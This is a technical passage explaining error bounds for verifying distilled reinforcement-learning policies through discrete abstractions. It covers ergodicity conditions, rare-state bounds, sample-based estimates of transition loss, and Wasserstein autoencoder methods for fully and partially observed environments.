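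The bound has three main conditions: the distilled policy must be memoryless, the discrete states must preserve labels such as "trap" exactly, and the environment must be ergodic, so that visits settle into a single long-run pattern covering all states. The corridor fails the last condition because the goal and the trap have no exit, but it would meet it if every finished run restarted at a sign.

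Small errors add up much as they do in the bound for controllers, with 1/(1 − γ) replacing the number of steps. At γ = 0.99, an *L* of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.99, and an *L* of 0.0001 gives about 0.01. As γ approaches 1, the discounted probability approaches the ordinary one, but the bound grows without limit.

The bound is also an average, so it constrains rare states only weakly. Delgrange and colleagues give a version for two particular states that map to the same discrete state. It multiplies the bound by the sum of 1/ξ for the two states, where ξ is a state's long-run frequency. If each state occurs once in 10,000 steps, the bound becomes 20,000 times as large.

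Measuring *L* directly would require many samples of what follows the same state and action. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate a larger quantity, the average of 1 − P̄, where P̄ is the probability that the learned model assigned to the discrete state that came next. They show that ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps are enough to estimate it to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence, that is about 22,000 steps for ε = 0.01 and about 219 million for ε = 0.0001.

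This quantity can be large even when the learned model is perfect. At each corridor step, the agent stays or leaves with probability 1/2 each, so a perfect model assigns probability 1/2 to whatever happens. The average over these steps is then 1/2, although the true *L* is 0, and the resulting bound is far above 1. The estimate is therefore useful mainly in environments that are close to deterministic.

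*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) replaces the variational autoencoder with one that is easier to train and distills policies up to ten times faster. Some of the distilled policies perform better than the originals, apparently because distillation removes some fragile behavior. This is a good reason to deploy the distilled policy, but it also shows that the two policies can behave differently, so the original network still has no guarantee.

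Applying these methods to recurrent policies requires extending them to partial observation. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) presents a method that learns belief updates together with a model of the environment. An error bound must then account for errors in the learned beliefs as well as in the model. The agent may also reach infinitely many beliefs, and the engineer would then still have to make the policy's memory finite before checking it with Storm.
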